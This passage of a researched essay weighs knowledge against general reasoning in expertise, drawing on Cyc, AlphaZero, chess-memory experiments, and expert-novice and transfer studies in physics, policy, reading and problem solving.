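Lenat and Feigenbaum made the strongest case for knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which they presented in 1987 and expanded in 1991. Without knowledge, they wrote, "all you have left is search and reasoning, and that isn't enough". The thresholds are the amounts of knowledge a program needs to reach each level of ability. With too little, it cannot even state a problem sensibly. With more, it can solve typical cases, and with enough, it performs as an expert and further facts rarely help.

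They also hypothesized that a program needs breadth, because in an unexpected situation it has to fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with distant fields. This explained why expert systems were brittle. As a remedy, people would write down common sense by hand until a program knew enough to learn more by reading. Eventually it would go beyond human knowledge by doing its own research.

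Lenat had begun the first stage in 1984 with Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its staff encoded facts, for example that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 Lenat and his colleagues described the project as work for the coming decade. In 1990 he and R. V. Guha put the target at about 100 million axioms and argued that the project might finish within five more years.

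By 1995 the staff had put in about 100 person-years of work and entered roughly a million axioms, a hundredth of the target. Cyc found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers turn questions about heart patients into database queries. But it never began to learn mainly by reading. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending, without the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted.

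This is a serious failure for the plan, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that competence needs knowledge, because Cyc tested only one way of acquiring and storing knowledge. Much of what people know is hard to write as logical statements, and each new statement must fit with millions of others. Programs that learn from data avoid both difficulties.

### AlphaZero produces its own knowledge

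In December 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will probably win. At first these estimates are random. AlphaZero uses them to guide a search through possible continuations and plays the move that the search favours. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's choices and its forecast of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the search better in the next games.

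AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, over 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 28 and drawing 72. Critics objected that Stockfish had run under unfavourable settings, but AlphaZero won a later match of 1,000 games by 155 wins to 6. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by choosing better which positions to examine.

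DeepMind had separated the two components in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. The full program was rated 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, choosing moves without any search, was rated 3,055, roughly level with the program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015. Stored knowledge thus produced strong play by itself, and reasoning made it much stronger. But the network had gained that knowledge by learning from the better moves that the search found.

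AlphaZero fits neither camp. Like GPS, it applies one method to several subjects, but it plays almost at random before training. It also depends on a large store of learned patterns, as Feigenbaum would have expected, although no expert supplied them. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that the program did not start from nothing, because people had built in the search procedure and the rules.

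Those rules were essential because they let AlphaZero try any move freely and determine with certainty who had won. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned to plan without consulting the rules during its search, but it still played millions of games in which the rules decided the result. A person would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million games at ten a day. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn without human examples when it can generate its own and check them perfectly, which is impossible in most fields with little data.

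### What became of the forecasts

A forecast that missed its date may still rest on a sound premise. One way to tell is to check whether its method eventually succeeded with more time and computing power. The table applies this test to the 1957 forecasts and to Cyc. It also includes DeepMind's October 2017 hope that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might help with problems such as protein folding.

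| Forecast and premise | Due | Outcome | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion, through selective search like a person's | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Timing, and much of the premise |
| Important new theorem, through rules of thumb | 1967 | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996 | Mainly timing |
| Music that critics value, through programmed composition | 1967 | In the 1990s listeners mistook a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing | Timing, and a vague standard |
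| Most psychological theories as programs, because programs can simulate thought | 1967 | Never became the norm | Premise |
| Cyc learns by reading, once people have entered enough common sense | Mid-1990s | Still not its main way of learning decades later | Premise |
| Methods like AlphaGo Zero's help with protein folding | No date | AlphaFold predicted protein structures accurately in 2020 | Premise about method |

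Simon and Newell correctly forecast that a machine could win at chess, but the general methods of 1957 did not make Deep Blue's victory possible. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and relied on chess knowledge that its engineers and grandmasters had put in.

EQP is the best evidence for their side. It found its proof after a search of about eight days, using general methods for handling equations and no large store of mathematical knowledge. A long search could work there because every step followed exact rules and the program could detect a finished proof. Mathematicians might dispute whether the result was important enough to satisfy the forecast.

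The psychology forecast depended as much on what psychologists would choose to do as on what computers could do. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that treating a program as a psychological theory is a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon. The forecast was also hard to disprove because it allowed "qualitative statements" about programs to count.

The hoped-for result in protein folding came within three years, but by a different method. No set of rules lets a program easily check whether a predicted protein shape is right, so AlphaFold could not learn by playing against itself. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades.

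## 1973 onwards: what chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, some of them among the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. In 1946 he reported that the strongest players did not consider more moves than the others or look much further ahead, but spent their time on better moves. Deep Blue, by contrast, beat Kasparov by examining far more positions than he could. By de Groot's account, the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

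De Groot then showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces back correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest subject, a strong club player, got about half right.

### Five seconds at the board

Herbert Simon, who had helped to build GPS, and his colleague William Chase repeated this test and added a control for general memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied only three people: Hans Berliner, a master and former world champion of chess by post; a Class A player (a strong club player); and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Most positions came from published games, and the rest were real positions with the pieces moved to random squares. The table gives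 the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt.

| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle game with shuffled pieces | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The figures for shuffled boards were read from a graph. If the master simply had a better memory, he should have beaten the others on those boards too, but he did slightly worse.

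His 16 pieces were well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters had recalled. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the reason, because some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he could not get the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions, he recalled 81 per cent of the pieces, the Class A player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, yet he recalled those hardly better than the other five, so he was not just remembering whole games.

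### Fifty thousand patterns

Chase and Simon explained the master's recall by chunks, familiar patterns that a person stores in memory and recalls as one unit. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* gives the example that someone who knows the digits of pi can remember 31415926535 as a single item, but has to remember 9201844341 digit by digit. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, but an item can be large. If a master has room for about five chunks and recalls twenty or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five pieces on average.

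To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players glanced at the original, placed a few pieces and glanced again. They usually placed pieces from the same glance within two seconds of one another, but took about three seconds to place the next piece when they glanced again first. Chase and Simon assumed that people took in one chunk per glance, so in the memory test they treated a pause of more than two seconds as a break between chunks. Pairs of pieces placed without a pause tended to be related, either because one defended the other or because they were neighbouring pawns. Pairs separated by a pause were related only a little more often than pieces picked at random.

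All three players grouped pieces by nearly the same relations, but the master's groups were larger and he recalled more of them. Chase and Simon concluded that practice turns slow deduction into "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". On this view, much of what looks like reasoning in a master is stored knowledge, even if he once had to reason to acquire it.

The estimate of 50,000 chunks came from a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973. The program learned patterns of pieces, and they tested its recall with the same memory test. It recalled more than Class A players but less than masters. Extrapolating from its scores, they estimated that a grandmaster's recall would require between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. The usual figure of 50,000 is a round number within that range and roughly the number of words a competent speaker of English knows. Simon and Chase thought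 that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

The range is wide because recall grows slowly as the number of patterns, or chunks, increases. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that a later program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 added about as many percentage points as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A small error in measuring a master's recall therefore greatly changes the estimated number of chunks.

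The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the true number of chunks was much smaller. If players store general ideas, such as a king sheltering behind three pawns, a single chunk could cover either player's king on either side of the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Flipping a board keeps every attack and defence, and almost always leaves the position just as good for each side, so a player who remembered only how the pieces relate should recall the mirror image equally well.

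Players recalled fewer pieces when the flip exchanged left and right. Masters recalled 77 per cent of the pieces on boards that kept left and right in place and 63 per cent on boards that swapped them. Experts, the level below master, recalled 50 and 39 per cent, and Class A players 35 and 28. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4 that a program lost when it stored every pattern together with its exact squares.

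This is good evidence that much of a master's memory is for particular pieces on particular squares. The evidence about colour is weaker. Flipping a board from top to bottom, which turns White's position into Black's, made no reliable difference to recall, but most common patterns occur in games for both colours, so players could have stored both versions. Players also recalled all the mirror images far more easily than shuffled boards.

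The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma swapped two quarters of a board and found that players recalled the moved quarters even less well than random positions. When he instead built a board from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its usual place, they recalled it about as well as a real position. Such a board has no single plan behind it, so good recall does not seem to require understanding the position as a whole.

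### A small advantage on random boards

For two decades, textbooks taught that a master's advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Chase and Simon tested only three players, too few to detect a small advantage. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1 time in 500.

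Stronger players recalled random boards better by about one piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five pieces on real positions. Gobet and Simon argued that random boards contain a few familiar fragments, or chunks, by chance, and that players who know more chunks notice more of them. Their program, which stored only chunks, also recalled random boards better as it learned more. Guessing does not explain the difference, because masters did not put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Better general memory probably doesn't either, because Soviet psychologists who tested top masters in the 1920s found them no better than other people on memory tests unrelated to chess.

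Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for the same effect in other fields in their meta-analysis, *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*. It includes programmers who saw lines of code in scrambled order, musicians who saw random notes and taxi drivers who heard street names in random order. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments. Across the 28 that reported enough detail, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered it to 0.29.

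| Field | Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | 0.69 |
| Games | 11 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 6 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 3 | 0.30 |
| Other | 3 | 0.24 |

The last two figures could be due to chance. Sala and Gobet doubt that musicians really have the largest advantage. Some of the musicians had to recall only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, so even a random sequence was likely to contain familiar intervals.

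These results fit the explanation based on knowledge at least as well as the idea that experts have better memories in general, because researchers always made the random material from the expert's own field. A programmer who remembers scrambled code well might not remember scrambled music well.

### Templates or constraints

According to chunk theory, a person can hold only a few chunks in mind at once, so a second task between seeing a board and rebuilding it should have erased most of the memory. But strong players lost little. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that chunks a player uses often grow into templates. A template contains about a dozen pieces that usually stand together after a particular opening, and has blank slots for the details that vary from game to game. A master recognises the opening and only has to fill in the slots. Learning one template may take hours, and Gobet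 and Simon expected masters to have several thousand.

In 1998 Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang offered a rival explanation, the constraint attunement hypothesis, which holds that experts remember more because they notice regularities that matter to the goals of their field. If White is attacking on one wing, for example, many arrangements of pieces become unlikely, and a player who sees this has fewer possibilities to choose from. The more regular the material, the larger the expert's advantage should be, and material with no regularity should give no advantage.

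Researchers could not use ordinary random boards to decide between the theories, because they had made these boards by shuffling the pieces of a real game. Each board still had one king of each colour and a plausible number of pawns, so masters might have known what pieces to expect. Vicente and Wang suggested choosing the pieces at random as well as their positions. Gobet and Waters used this method in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, and on one of their boards Black had three knights. They tested 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. The table gives the percentage of pieces that each group recalled after five seconds.

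| Group | Players | Real position | Shuffled pieces | Pieces also chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 7 | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Masters and experts | 12 | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Classes A and B | 10 | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Classes C and D | 7 | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Skill still made a difference on the last kind of board, though grandmasters did slightly worse than masters. After adjusting for age and visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about one and a quarter more pieces out of 25 than an average club player. Their program, which used chunks and templates, had predicted a difference of about one and a half. The result counts against Vicente and Wang, who had predicted no difference, but the effect is very small. Their broader idea, that experts' advantage grows as the material becomes more regular, fits the table well.

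The program also overestimated grandmasters' recall on boards where Gobet and Waters had randomised only a third of the pieces. It predicted 53 per cent, and they recalled 28. Some players said they had concentrated on one part of these boards, which may explain part of the gap. The version of the program that came closest to the grandmasters on real positions had about 300,000 chunks, six times the usual estimate. Estimates of how many patterns a master remembers thus depend heavily on the program that researchers use.

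This dispute mattered more to the people in it than it does to the question of whether reasoning makes up for missing knowledge, because both theories attribute a master's recall to what the master has learned about chess.

### Recognition and search

In these experiments, nobody had to choose a move. In 1982 Holding and Robert Reynolds showed players partly random positions for eight seconds. Stronger players recalled no more of these than weaker ones, but when players then had to pick a move, the stronger ones picked better moves. Holding took this as evidence that skill lies in searching ahead and judging the results, not in recognising patterns. But when Guy Lories showed players the same kind of position for a full minute in 1987, the stronger players recalled more. Players choosing a move may therefore have had time to find familiar patterns that they missed in eight seconds.

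De Groot's finding about search is also narrower than people often think. His weaker players were still good, and he used only a few positions. In 1981 Neil Charness tested ordinary players over a wider range of skill and found that the stronger ones did look further ahead. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that on complicated positions, with enough time, the best players searched more moves and searched more deeply.

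Fast chess gives another way to compare the two abilities. In blitz, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or seven to eight seconds a move over forty moves. Bruce Burns analysed blitz tournaments in 2004 and found that the results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. Gobet and Simon had earlier examined exhibition matches in which Kasparov played several masters at once, so he had only a fraction of their thinking time. He performed about a hundred rating points below his usual level, which still placed him among the best players in the world.

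Someone who calculates well in three minutes probably also calculates well in eight seconds, so the same people could rank highest even if search mattered a great deal. The 81 per cent is therefore not recognition's share of skill. The quality of the moves is a better test. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported a computer analysis of grandmasters' games. They found about seven serious mistakes per thousand moves when each player had less than half an hour, and about five in slow games. Extra time to think prevented more than a quarter of the blunders, even among players with an enormous store of patterns.

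Recognition and search also depend on each other. In Chase and Simon's theory, a master who imagines a move recognises patterns in the imagined position, and those patterns suggest the next move to consider. AlphaGo Zero combined its network and search in a similar way.

A study of opening specialists separates general chess skill from knowledge of particular positions better than blitz does. In 2009 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave players positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. Within their speciality, players recalled positions and solved problems about as well as players rated about 200 points (one standard deviation) higher. They also considered fewer moves there than in other openings, and followed each one further. Their general chess skill was the same in both cases, so how well and how deeply they reasoned depended on what they knew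 about that kind of position.

The loss of 200 points is large, but a master who loses that much still plays far better than most people. Much of a player's skill therefore carries over from one opening to another, as one would expect if the openings share tactics and endings, though this is only near transfer within a single game.

Knowledge can also block reasoning that people are capable of. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, chess players tried to solve problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution often kept even experts from finding the better one, which they could find when the familiar one was absent. This effect lowered their performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker, or about 600 rating points. Stronger players were less affected.

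Top players of ordinary chess rely on memorising many opening moves, as Banks (2026) explains in *Chess960 still results in white having an advantage, finds study*. Masters know about 100,000 opening moves by heart, according to an estimate based on 76,562 games from 2008. In the 1990s the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a version of chess that takes memorised openings away by shuffling the pieces on the back row, giving 960 possible starting positions. If those openings were most of what separated the best players from the rest, the rankings should change a great deal in shuffled chess.

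The direct test would be to compare players' ratings in ordinary and shuffled chess, but recent research has examined the starting positions instead. *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* (Colodro, 2026) describes how Marc Barthelemy used chess engines to evaluate all 960 starting positions and found the ordinary one statistically typical. Tournament results provide some evidence about players. Wesley So won the first official world championship in shuffled chess in 2019 and Hikaru Nakamura won the next in 2022, and both were already among the strongest players at ordinary chess. Memorised openings are therefore probably not what makes a top player. These results don't show that reasoning does, though, because the pawns start in their usual places and many middle games soon look familiar.

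### Recall is not play

Recall measures chess skill only roughly. In Gobet and Waters' sample, the correlation between players' ratings and their recall of real positions was 0.68, which accounts for a little under half of the variation in ratings. People can also learn to recall positions without learning to play well. In 1990 Anders Ericsson and Margaret Harris trained a person with little knowledge of chess for about fifty hours, after which the trainee could recall game positions about as well as a master. That much memory practice is unlikely to teach someone to play like a master. To help a player win, remembered patterns must be connected to what to do next, and the five-second test does not measure those connections.

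Chess players also have unusually good conditions for acquiring knowledge, because they learn the result within hours and similar positions recur across millions of recorded games. A scientist may wait years to find out whether a hypothesis was right, and may never meet the same kind of problem fifty times. If expertise in science depends on patterns as it does in chess, scientists in a field with little data cannot have the same kind of expertise as a grandmaster. They may make up for this by reasoning, or they may be worse at their work than grandmasters are at chess. Experiments on chess players cannot show which, because every strong player in them has had thousands of hours of practice with quick results and recurring positions.

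## 1980 to 2002: experts and novices given the same problem

From the late 1970s, psychologists turned to comparing experts and novices in subjects other than chess. They gave both groups the same problem and often asked them to think aloud. Much of this work began with physics, where textbooks supply problems with definite answers.

### Working forwards and working backwards

Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reviewed the early results in *Science* in 1980. In a passage that Hambrick (1998) quotes, they complained that people "explain" skill by calling it talent or intuition, as a physician in Molière explained the effects of opium by its "dormitive property". They instead looked at the order in which people use what they know.

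Suppose a problem asks how long a car takes to travel 24 metres from rest, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. A novice typically starts from the unknown, the time. It equals the final speed divided by the acceleration, so the novice looks for an equation that gives the final speed. Speed squared is twice the acceleration times the distance, or 144, so the speed is 12 metres per second and the time is 4 seconds. An expert starts from the given acceleration and distance, works out the speed at once, and then gets the time.

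Experts and novices use the same equations, but the novice has to search for them. The novice's method is essentially means-ends analysis, which Herbert Simon had built into GPS as a model of human thought. The physicists mostly worked forwards instead. In a 1978 comparison of one expert and one novice, the expert needed about a quarter of the time. But the problems were easy for the experts. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, point out that physicists could solve such familiar problems by recognition. Working forwards may therefore show only that someone has met many problems of the same kind.

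Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied what people notice before they start calculating. Eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted by physical law, and six of them paired two dissimilar-looking problems because conservation of energy solves both.

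The doctoral students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices. If they had simply recognised each problem, they should have been faster, so they were probably working out which law applied. That is reasoning, though only someone who knows the laws can do it.

One problem in a later experiment shows how this difference affects the answer. It asked how far a spring compresses when a block falls onto it from a given height. After reading only that a block was dropped from a height, a physicist suggested conservation of energy, and she eventually set the block's energy at the top equal to the spring's at the bottom. A novice wrote down the force of gravity and the force of the spring and set them equal. With a 2-kilogram block, a drop of half a metre and a spring that takes 1,000 newtons to compress by a metre, the physicist's method gives about 16 centimetres.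 The novice's method gives 2 centimetres, which is how far the spring would be compressed once the block finally came to rest.

The two novices in that experiment had earned an A in mechanics. Chi and colleagues also asked experts and other students to circle the words that mattered for judging a problem's difficulty. The experts almost always chose words that novices had circled too, but the novices inferred less from them. Chi, Glaser and Rees conclude in *Expertise in Problem Solving* that gaps in knowledge, including knowledge of when to use a law, seem to stop novices from making the inferences a solution needs.

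The contrast between the groups was probably less sharp than it first appeared. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They found a large overlap between the better-prepared introductory students and physics graduate students.

### Chemists plan Soviet farming

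Physics students know less physics than their teachers, but they have also had less practice at reasoning. To test whether reasoning is enough without knowledge, researchers need people who reason well but know little about the subject, and James Voss, Sherman Tyler and Laurie Yengo found them in a chemistry department.

In a study published in 1983, they asked people to imagine heading the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity and having to raise production. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised elsewhere (in Latin America, for example), chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. The table summarises the results as Schunn and Anderson report them.

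| Group | Time spent analysing the problem | Solutions | Arguments for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | Much | Few, abstract | Long |
| Other political scientists | Much | Few, abstract | Short |
| Chemists | Little | Many, concrete | Short |
| Students | Little | Many, concrete | Short |

The chemists had doctorates and research careers, but they approached the problem just as the undergraduates did. If scientific reasoning made up for missing knowledge, they should at least have analysed the problem more carefully than the students did. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether reasoning is sufficient, because the chemists were proven reasoners working in an unfamiliar field, on the kind of problem that forecasters have in mind, such as strategy or policy.

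Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them on this problem. That would be a reason to think that reasoning and knowledge are distinct. It would not support the claim that reasoning is sufficient, because the chemists would still have needed the knowledge to use their skills.

The study has limits, though. The students were taking a course on Soviet policy, so they probably knew more about the subject than the chemists, who may have matched them by reasoning better. Voss and his colleagues compared the form of the answers and did not assess whether the plans would have raised harvests. The Soviet specialists had little chance to learn whether such advice worked. The study also did not test the chemists after a month of reading about Soviet farms, so it doesn't show how quickly they would have learned.

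Jan Maarten Schraagen's 1993 study had a better measure of quality. He asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. Psychologists from other specialities were as systematic as researchers on the senses, and far more systematic than students. But specialists rated the other psychologists' designs much lower than those of the researchers on the senses. The designs were logical but had practical problems that made them unlikely to work. In this case reasoning skill carried over between specialities, at least within psychology, but was not enough to produce a good design.

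### Research skills that psychologists share

Schunn and Anderson tried to separate the research skills that carry over between fields from those that only specialists have. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and thirty undergraduates from Carnegie Mellon University. Everyone had to explain why people remember material better when they spread out their practice. One theory was that memories become tied to the surroundings and mood in which people learn, and that spreading out practice ties them to a wider variety of both. The other was that people forget material more slowly when they meet it at long intervals, because they are likely to need it for longer.

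Participants tested the theories on a computer that simulated experiments. They could vary six things, such as the kind of memory test and the gap between practice sessions, and saw the results of each experiment before designing the next. The simulated results contradicted the first theory and largely fitted the second.

Before the study, Schunn and Anderson wrote each skill as an if-then rule, much like those in MYCIN. They expected all the psychologists to follow any rule that needed no facts about memory, such as holding constant a variable that is irrelevant to the theory. Their approach was a modern form of Thorndike's identical elements, and it predicted the results well. To check whether differences came from general ability, they split the undergraduates into two halves by their scores on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The halves averaged 728 and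 586 out of 800.

| Measure | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Students, higher maths (14) | Students, lower maths (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking basic rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Defended a conclusion by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment too easy or too hard to be useful | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

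The two groups of psychologists match on the first three rows, which measure shared skills. The last row needs specialist knowledge, because only someone familiar with memory tests knows which will be too easy. The differences in that row could be due to chance, since 17 per cent here is one person. The groups differed more clearly on another specialist skill, choosing how long to wait before testing people. One of the theories made it important to use delays in the same range as the gaps between practice sessions. The memory researchers always did this, while the other psychologists often did not.

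Across all ten shared skills, students with higher maths scores did only slightly better than the rest, so the psychologists' lead probably comes more from training than from general ability. This is some of the best evidence that a kind of reasoning can carry over between research fields. But it covers only ten psychologists, and their fields share statistics and methods, so the skills did not have to transfer far. The shared skills also did not guarantee the right answer. All four memory researchers concluded that the first theory was wrong, but a much smaller share of the other participants did, even among the psychologists.

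Schunn and Anderson thought science might depend less on recognition than chess does, because a scientist's problems are new by definition. They did not test how researchers choose questions or invent theories.

### Poor readers who know baseball

Another way to separate knowledge from ability is to study people who have one without the other. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested 624 American seventh and eighth graders and chose 64 of them. Half were good readers and half were poor, and half of each group knew a lot about baseball. The 64 pupils read a 625-word account of half an inning, re-enacted it with wooden figures and retold it.

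Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, ran two similar studies in Germany using a story about a football match, with 576 and 185 children in the third, fifth and seventh grades. They grouped the children by knowledge of football and by score on a test of verbal ability. The table shows average scores from both research teams. For football, it includes only the seventh-graders.

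| Task | High knowledge, high ability | High knowledge, low ability | Low knowledge, high ability | Low knowledge, low ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball: ideas retold, of 197 | 131.5 | 113.8 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Baseball: correct moves with figures, of 40 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Football: ideas recalled, of 36 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Football: contradictions spotted, of 3 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

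Knowledge more than made up for low ability in both sports. Poor readers who knew baseball retold 114 ideas, while good readers who did not know it retold 68.

Recht and Leslie also reported that reading ability had no significant effect, a claim teachers often repeat. *Some context on context* (2020) warns that people know the study mainly from simplified, second-hand versions. Good readers did better on both baseball tasks in the table, at each level of knowledge. Recht and Leslie tested eight measures together, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Their published averages and variances are enough to test each measure separately. If reading ability made no difference, a lead as large as the good readers' would occur about 1 time in 100 for the retelling and about 3 times in 1,000 for the figures. Reading ability probably did help, although knowledge had more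 than three times as large an effect on the retelling.

In the football study, verbal ability typically explained 1 to 3 per cent of the differences between children, while knowledge usually explained more than 25 per cent. Ability mattered more in spotting contradictions, but only among the seventh-graders. This task was the closest to pure reasoning, because some contradictions could be spotted without knowing football. In one, the hero was fast in one passage and sluggish in another.

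Both teams had made their texts easy. The baseball passage was at about fifth-grade level, and the pupils could ask for help with hard words. Schneider and colleagues contrast their result with a 1981 experiment in which fifth-graders read a harder passage about robots and the able children did clearly better. Schneider's team suggests that general ability matters more when a task is difficult and nobody knows much about it. Fields with little data are in a similar situation, and this is the best argument in these studies for the forecasters' side.

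In 2002 David Hambrick and Randall Engle tested whether ability still helps people who know a great deal. They played simulated radio broadcasts of baseball games to 181 adults aged 18 to 86 and asked them what had happened. They also measured working memory capacity, which is how much someone can keep in mind while doing something else. Baseball knowledge had the larger effect, but working memory also helped. *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance* (Hahn and Kellogg, 2018) reports that working memory helped most among people who knew the most about baseball.

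Later results disagree about that last point. Some studies have found that ability matters less as knowledge grows, others that it matters more or just as much, and the answer may differ between tasks. Hahn and Kellogg had 70 students watch recorded games. Knowledge and working memory each improved recall, but neither changed the effect of the other, and keeping six digits in mind hurt recall regardless of knowledge. Among geologists, by contrast, a measure of spatial ability predicted skill at mapping bedrock only in those with less knowledge. Most of these studies measure recall, but in *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making*, Glavaš, Pandžić and Domijan (2023) asked professional, amateur and recreational footballers to pick the best next move. Working memory made its own contribution to their performance too.

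### Selected as well as trained

When a physicist outperforms an undergraduate, training in physics is only one possible reason. Universities admit people to doctoral programmes partly for their ability, and many of those who struggle leave. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, describe the same problem in chess. Chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which could mean that chess improves ability, that able people take up the game, or that less able players give it up. Comparing experts with novices at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

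Selection can also hide the effect of ability among experts. If ability and skill had a correlation of 0.50 in the whole population, and experts varied only half as much in ability, the correlation among experts would be about 0.28, even though ability mattered just as much for each of them. Hambrick and colleagues report that fluid ability had a correlation of 0.33 with skill among unranked chess players and only 0.10 among ranked ones. A narrower range of ability among the ranked players could produce a similar pattern even if knowledge does not replace ability. The two groups also differed in age, since nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young. In ordinary jobs, where samples are much larger, cognitive ability still predicts performance after long experience.

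The studies of baseball and football partly avoid the problem, because they compare people of different ability who have similar knowledge. But nobody assigned children to learn about baseball, and those who knew about it probably also liked it and may have paid more attention to the story.

Selection weakens the evidence wherever experts did better, because people choose their fields. For example, people who enjoy arguing about policy may choose political science, which could explain the political scientists' lead over the chemists. Selection can't explain why the chemists resembled the students, since both selection and training should have favoured the chemists. Only random assignment could separate the two effects, and researchers can practically assign people to a course in reasoning, though hardly to a career in Soviet studies.

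## 1980 to 2020: attempts to teach thinking that carries over

From 1980 on, psychologists ran many experiments in which they gave people a story, a lesson or a month of exercises and then tested them on something different.

### The tumour and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects reached it, and both needed prompting.

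Some students at the University of Michigan first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends a small group down each road, timed to arrive together. The table gives the share of students who then thought of using several weak rays, including those who gave incomplete answers.

| What students read first | Hint that a story might help | Students | Found the answer |
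|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| A story with the same troop movements, but for a parade | Yes | 45 | 49% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, memorised | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, memorised | No | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, memorised | No | 17 | 41% |

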